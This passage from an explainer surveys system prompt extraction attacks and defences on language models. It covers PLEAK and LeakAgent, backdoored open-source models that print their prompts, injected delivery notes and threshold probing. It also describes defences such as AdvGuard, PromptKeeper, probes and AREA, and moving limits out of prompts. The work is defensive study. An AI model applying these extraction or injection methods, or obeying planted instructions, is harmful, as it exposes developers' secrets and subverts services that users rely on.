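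OpenAI hosts other people's prompts too. Its general view that model safety problems don't suit a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults) doesn't show whether it considers a custom GPT's prompt a secret. Microsoft seemed to lean towards secrecy in 2024, when Jiang and colleagues cited its AI bounty programme as evidence that companies mean to hide system prompts from users.

### Telling the model not to disclose

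The easiest defence to add is a line marking the prompt as confidential, as in the stock assistant's instructions. It relies on the instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a retrieved document. Models learn this ranking in training, but Serpa and colleagues stress that nothing in the models' architecture enforces it.

The line works much better on some models than on others. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tried three attacks on three collections of prompts. They also tested a filter that refuses to answer when the model's text copies the prompt. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates for each model.

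| Model | No defence | Instruction not to disclose | Filter for copied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B) | 67–99% | 0–17% | 0–32% |
| Falcon-3 (7B) | 54–95% | 1–79% | 1–7% |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 68–89% | 65–75% | 0–21% |
| GPT-4 | 46–99% | 0% | 0–1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29–80% | 0% | 0–2% |

The zeros for the two GPT models probably overstate the protection, since most of the defended custom GPTs that Xue tested still leaked. For any one model and prompt collection, the three attacks have the same success rate against the instruction, although their rates differ without it. Three different attacks are unlikely to match exactly on every model, so the published figures may come from one test. Das and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the reply was very close in meaning to the whole prompt, which leaves out many partial leaks.

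Smaller models did even worse in other tests. Jiang and colleagues added a non-disclosure instruction to prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It worked in 18% of cases when the attacker asked for the prompt. It never worked when the attacker reconstructed the prompt from answers to ordinary questions, because the model had no reason to refuse them.

Developers can also put reminders before and after each user message, which researchers call a sandwich defence. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested it against PLEAK's optimised queries. Exact recovery of the prompt fell from 73% to 28% on GPT-2, but only from 95% to 90% on the much newer Qwen2.5.

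Recent models from the leading companies follow such instructions far better than these small ones, as the 50 that kept Nevan's planted code secret suggest. For a service built on one of them, the confidentiality line is short and worth including, but it can't be the only protection for anything valuable.

### Checking what the model writes

A filter that checks replies for copied prompt text misses translated or disguised copies. PromptKeeper instead uses the model's own probabilities, without comparing texts, to estimate whether a reply depends on the hidden prompt.

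For a reply r of n tokens to a query q, the software calculates the average log-probability

M(r) = (1/n) Σᵢ log Pr(rᵢ | p, q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

A passage copied from p tends to score high, because the model finds each next token easy to predict. The rest works as follows:

1. Before launch, the developer collects replies that the model wrote with the prompt in place, and replies to unrelated questions that it wrote without any prompt. The software calculates M for both groups.
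2. For each new reply, it works out the ratio Λ = g₁(M) / g₀(M), where g₁ and g₀ describe how common that value of M is with and without the prompt.
3. If Λ falls below a cut-off, the user gets the reply. The developer sets the cut-off so that only a small share α of the prompt-dependent replies would pass, 5% in the main experiments.
4. Otherwise the software discards the reply, and the model answers again with a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions.

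Refusing in step 4 would be simpler, but a refusal can leak information. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an email assistant that had a secret limit of 100 words. The attacker told the model to repeat a sentence stating the limit, trying numbers from 20 to 200. The service repeated the sentence for most numbers but gave no reply for numbers near 100. With the dummy prompt, it repeated the sentence every time.

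The stock assistant's filter has the same flaw, since it blocks any reply that repeats a full line of the prompt. An attacker who has guessed the wording of the reorder rule can ask the model to repeat it with 30 units, then 35, then 40, and learn the threshold from which reply is blocked.

PromptKeeper did very well in Jiang and colleagues' own tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the average similarity between replies to attacks and the hidden prompt from 91.0 to 73.1, about the same as the 73.2 measured when the model had no prompt. The score for reconstructing the prompt from ordinary answers also fell, from 90.9 to 85.0, compared with 83.0 with no prompt.

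However, the replies that the method treats as leaking in step 1 are ordinary replies to users, written with the prompt in place. Useful answers from the stock assistant also depend on the prompt, so a test that lets through only 5% of such replies seems likely to reject many good answers. A user who asks about gloves could then get an answer from a general chatbot that has no information about the warehouse. Jiang and colleagues report a good balance between secrecy and usefulness, but later tests found a large loss of usefulness.

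PromptKeeper also needs the probability of every token in the reply, which many rented models don't provide. If a service rewrites its prompt for each question, the developer has to repeat the calibration each time or find an approximation that takes less computation.

### Spotting an attack before the reply

A defence can instead examine the user's questions, but this is difficult to do one question at a time. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 rewrote suspicious queries before they reached the model. When a query asked the model to ignore the earlier instructions and spell-check them, GPT-3.5 removed the demand to ignore them but kept the request to spell-check them, which is the part that extracts the prompt.

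AdvGuard, the system that Nayan and colleagues built, looks for patterns across a whole session. Attackers who refine their requests tend to send many similar ones, so AdvGuard proceeds in stages:

1. A small language model, trained on known extraction attempts, gives each query a risk score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.8 blocks the query.
2. AdvGuard converts each remaining query into a vector and links it to the most similar earlier query, if the two are similar enough.
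3. Linked queries form groups. For each group, AdvGuard adds up the similarities of its links, and a statistical test picks out groups whose total is unusually large.
4. A second trained classifier examines how the links in such a group connect. If the pattern resembles an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The last stage is there because honest users also repeat themselves, for instance when they keep revising a letter. It cut the share of harmless queries wrongly flagged from 6.7% to 3.2% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

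When a tenth of the queries in a stream were attacks, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless queries. Its advantage was greatest against LeakAgent, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. AdvGuard caught at least 94% of LeakAgent's queries, while two existing tools that check each query separately caught about 35% and 71%. With AdvGuard in front of four small models, PLEAK and LeakAgent recovered at most 1% of prompts exactly, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence.

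The session analysis starts only when a group reaches 30 queries. Until then, AdvGuard relies on the risk score, which caught at least 95% of attacks in one test but only 69% in another. Many extraction attacks need far fewer than 30 attempts, and some succeed on the second message. An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts. Nayan and colleagues excluded this tactic from their threat model, arguing that it makes the attack more expensive. It does, but hardly by enough to stop an attacker when accounts are free.

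False alarms would probably matter more in practice than in these tests. Suppose warehouse staff ask 1,000 harmless questions a week and an attacker asks one. At a 3.4% false-positive rate, AdvGuard would flag about 34 harmless questions for that one attack. Warehouse questions are also unusually alike, since people ask about the same gloves every day, and the final classifier uses only how similar the questions are and how they connect, not their meaning.

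Another approach examines the model's internal state. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I've Decided to Leak*, sent 44 attacks to models with 212 different system prompts. For each combination they recorded h, a list of numbers taken from inside the model after it had read the query but before it wrote anything. They then trained a linear probe

ŷ = σ(W·h + b)

where W and b are learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability that the model will leak. In their terms, the probe detects an "intent" to leak. It needn't be anything so human: the result shows only that the internal state predicts the output.

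The probe predicts leaks well, with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.94 for all three models on prompts and attacks that were not in its training data. Because the probe doesn't inspect the reply, a translated leak is no harder to catch than a copied one. The researchers compared it with other methods on a mix of ordinary questions and attacks that used translation or encoding.

| Method | Share of leaks caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
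|---|---|---|
| Comparing the reply with the prompt | 65.9% | 92.4% |
| Asking another language model to judge the reply | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Linear probe | 89.1% | 91.0% |

A probe takes almost no compute to run, and about 128 training examples were enough for a fairly accurate one. But this comparison reused all 212 prompts, including those from training, and about a fifth of its queries led to leaks, so most alarms were bound to be correct. The figures imply that the probe flagged roughly 2.3% of harmless queries. At that rate, if one query in 1,000 were an attack, false alarms would outnumber correct ones by more than 20 to 1. That many false alarms may be tolerable if an alarm only triggers a closer check, but not if it cuts off the user.

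### Replacing the prompt with vectors

If the model never receives the prompt as text, it has no text to copy. Pape and colleagues therefore replace a written prompt s with a soft prompt ŝ that makes the model behave the same way. They start from random numbers and search for

ŝ = argmin Σᵤ [ CE(M(s, u), M(ŝ, u)) + KL(M(s, u), M(ŝ, u)) ]

where u runs over a set of sample questions. The cross-entropy CE is low when the new prompt leads the model to write the same tokens as the old one, and KL is low when it also assigns similar probabilities to the alternatives.

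They tried three ways of recovering the original from the vectors. Two generally failed, and the third, which needed the model's weights and the exact vectors, recovered individual words but no meaningful text. Someone who obtains the vectors might learn more with a translator trained for the purpose, like the one Kongsomjit and colleagues built.

Replacing a prompt's text with vectors hides its wording but does less to protect the service. A thief who has the vectors and the right base model can run the service without understanding the instructions. Someone with access only to the chatbot can still collect its answers and write a prompt that produces similar ones.

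The search only requires the vectors to reproduce rules that affect the answers to the sample questions. If none of the stock assistant's sample questions leads to an order above $5,000, the approval rule affects none of those answers, and the vectors may not reproduce it. The company could lose a safeguard by hiding it, and notice only when a large order went through without approval.

SysVec, a related method, adds a vector inside the model's intermediate layers instead of placing vectors before the user's text. It also has to learn the prompt's effects from examples.

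### The comparison on LeakBench

Yang and colleagues compared seven defences on LeakBench, a test they built from 50 published system prompts. It has 200 attack queries, drawn from security communities, earlier papers and PLEAK, for each of three small open-weight models. It also includes about 5,000 ordinary questions to test whether the service still works.

Four of the seven defences change the wording of the prompt, for example by adding a fake prompt or a repeated prefix. The other three are PromptKeeper, PromptObfuscation (the soft-prompt method of Pape and colleagues) and SysVec. A language model gave all the scores, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the results on Llama-3.1-8B for the seven defences, a plain non-disclosure instruction and AREA, Yang and colleagues' own defence.

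| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of answers | Consistency with the undefended service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four changes of wording | 5.63–7.09 | 7.13–7.59 | 6.59–7.03 |
| Instruction not to disclose | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

Changing the wording kept the service useful but did not stop the leaks. The two methods that remove the text almost stopped leakage but clearly lowered the quality of the answers. PromptKeeper did poorly on both leakage and quality here, although Jiang and colleagues had found it nearly perfect at preventing leaks on the same model. On the other two models, it leaked much less (2.58 and 2.53) but gave worse answers (3.99 and 4.45).

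Yang and colleagues attribute the lost quality to the variety of real questions. PromptKeeper relies on ordinary replies having similar average probabilities, and it flags many that don't. Its choice of reference replies may also contribute. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a defence's published results will hold for other prompts and questions.

### Attention drift and AREA

Why does an instruction not to disclose fail so often? Yang and colleagues looked for the answer in the model's attention weights. They combined 10 system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 attack queries, which gave 200,000 cases for each model. In each case they measured

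DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

where A_def is the average attention that the reply's tokens give to the defensive instruction, and A_adv is the average they give to the attack query. DAR tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, and the difference was already visible at the first token of the reply. The researchers call this attention drift.

They then traced the calculation to find where the attack query gains its advantage:

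1. Each token enters the last layer as a list of numbers, its hidden state. At this point the instruction and the attack query are about equally strong.
2. The model turns each hidden state into a key vector k. The attack query gains a very small lead.
3. It scores each key against a vector q, which represents what the next token needs: ℓᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d, where d is the length of the vectors. Here a clear gap opens. Yang and colleagues think this is because q reflects the user's latest request, so the words of that request match it best.
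4. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, aᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). The exponential enlarges differences between scores, and the gap grows sharply.

The measurements support the pattern better than they support the explanation of the last step. Yang and colleagues count only scores of zero or more because, they argue, the softmax makes negative ones negligible. But adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so zero has no special meaning. A token with a score of −0.1 still gets 82% as much weight as one with a score of 0.1. Their average scores for the two groups differ by less than 0.1 on all three models, which would give an attack token only about 10% more weight. A few tokens with much higher scores may be responsible for the rest.

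Low attention to the instruction could also be a result of the model complying, rather than the cause. A stronger test would raise the attention directly and change nothing else.

AREA (short for attention re-anchoring) comes close to such a test but isn't one, because it also trains the model's response. It keeps the written prompt and the defensive instruction, then inserts a soft prompt s before the user's message. The company tunes s to minimise

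λₜLₜ + λ_bL_b + λᵤLᵤ

where the λs set the importance of each part:

- Lₜ falls as the first token of the reply gives more attention to the defensive instruction than to the user's question.
- L_b falls as the model becomes more likely to answer an extraction attempt with a fixed refusal sentence, which the instruction specifies.
- Lᵤ rises if answers to ordinary questions depart from those of the undefended service.

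On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced leakage from 6.14 with the instruction alone to 1.40, and lowered answer quality only from 7.64 to 7.13. Results were similar on the other two models, with leakage of 1.57 and 2.06. Because s doesn't have to reproduce the whole prompt, tuning it took about nine minutes on one high-end GPU, compared with 26 to 39 minutes for PromptObfuscation and SysVec on the Llama models.

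AREA also remained effective in three working agents, one of which had a long prompt full of rules. PromptObfuscation badly damaged that agent's behaviour, as one would expect if the sample questions didn't cover every rule. The agents' software couldn't accept vectors, so the researchers converted the soft prompts into ordinary tokens. This makes the test less direct, but the result suggests that some of the benefit remains after conversion.

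A persistent attacker can still weaken AREA. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the attack queries for 90 rounds and kept the candidates whose replies came closest to the true prompt. Similarity in meaning to the prompt rose to about 0.67, compared with at most 0.13 for earlier targeted attacks. An outsider couldn't make that comparison with the true prompt, so 0.67 is an upper bound. The leaks were mostly paraphrases, which may still be a risk because an attacker doesn't always need the exact wording.

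LeakBench's scores don't measure what a leak is worth to an attacker, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A reply that reveals only the $5,000 limit might score low for leakage and still contain everything a dishonest supplier wants.

### Which defences a developer can use

Many developers rent a model and never touch its weights, which rules out much of this list.

| Defence | Access it needs | Available with a rented model? |
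|---|---|---|
| Instructions and changes of wording | The prompt | Yes |
| Filter for copied text | The prompt and the reply | Yes |
| AdvGuard | The user's queries, grouped by session | Yes |
| PromptKeeper | The probability of each token in the reply | Only if the provider returns it |
| Linear probe | The model's internal states | No, unless the provider runs it |
| PromptObfuscation and AREA | Weights for tuning, and usually a way to insert vectors | No, unless the provider offers it |
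| SysVec | Access to the model's intermediate layers | No, unless the provider offers it |

AREA is meant for the platform operator, which has the model's weights but can't retrain a shared model for every customer. A small company could also get access to the weights by hosting an open-weight model.

A company that runs an open-source model should take care where it downloads the model. *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that changes the vector for a single token and no other weights. Whenever that token appeared in a message, the model printed its system prompt. On a tampered copy of Mistral-7B, this recovered 98 of 100 prompts exactly. The copy otherwise behaved normally, so a company that downloaded it from an unofficial source would have little chance of noticing.

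### Making a leak harmless

A company can also design its service so that somebody who has read the entire prompt gains very little. This also protects against attacks that don't require knowing the prompt. Serpa and colleagues recount how, in 2023, a user told a Chevrolet dealership's sales chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, and it then accepted $1 for a 2024 Tahoe as a "legally binding offer". A few lines of code that reject low offers could have guaranteed a minimum price, which no prompt could have done.

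OWASP recommends keeping credentials and permission structures out of the prompt and enforcing important limits in software that behaves the same way every time. Serpa and colleagues give similar advice and add that a language model alone shouldn't make decisions with serious consequences.

The ordering system's key belongs in the program that carries out `place_order`. The model calls `place_order`, and the program adds the key when it contacts the ordering system. Since the model never receives the key, no request can extract it. The travel planner that exposed its developer's Amap key could have worked the same way.

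The company should move the reorder rule into the same program. At present, a delivery note with a false stock count might cause the model to order more. After the change, the program looks up the shelf count itself and rejects the order if 40 or more remain. It also fixes the quantity at 200 and takes the supplier from the company's records, so a false note can't change either. Knowing the threshold then gains a supplier almost nothing unless they can also falsify the stock database. The company can keep the numbers in a settings table, where they are as easy to change as they were in the prompt.

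Knowing the approval limit is still useful after the move, because a supplier could keep every order at $4,900. The program should therefore add up each supplier's orders over a day or a week and ask for approval when the total passes $5,000. The approval has to come from a manager's own login, because an attacker could write in the chat that the manager had agreed.

Once the program enforces these rules, the prompt no longer has to state the figures. When an order needs approval, the program can report this to the model, which passes it on to the employee. An attacker who extracts the prompt would then find neither the 40 nor the $5,000.

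The tools should have no more power than their jobs require. `check_stock` only needs to read the stock database. `read_delivery_note` is riskier because outsiders write the notes. OWASP suggests separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access, so one agent could read notes without being able to place orders. That agent should pass on only fixed fields, such as the item number and quantity. If it passed on free text, an instruction hidden in the note could reach the agent that places orders.

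The confidentiality line can stay, since it may discourage casual requests and the service's security no longer depends on it. The filter for copied lines is less clearly worth keeping, because a blocked reply can confirm an attacker's guess about the prompt, which now contains much less to protect.

Even after all these changes, a hidden instruction in a delivery note could make the assistant misreport what the note says. No permission check would catch this, because the assistant is allowed to summarise notes. A competitor could also still copy the prompt's wording. That hardly matters to the wholesaler, which sells gloves, but a company that sells the prompt itself has more reason to use a defence such as AREA and accept somewhat worse answers.
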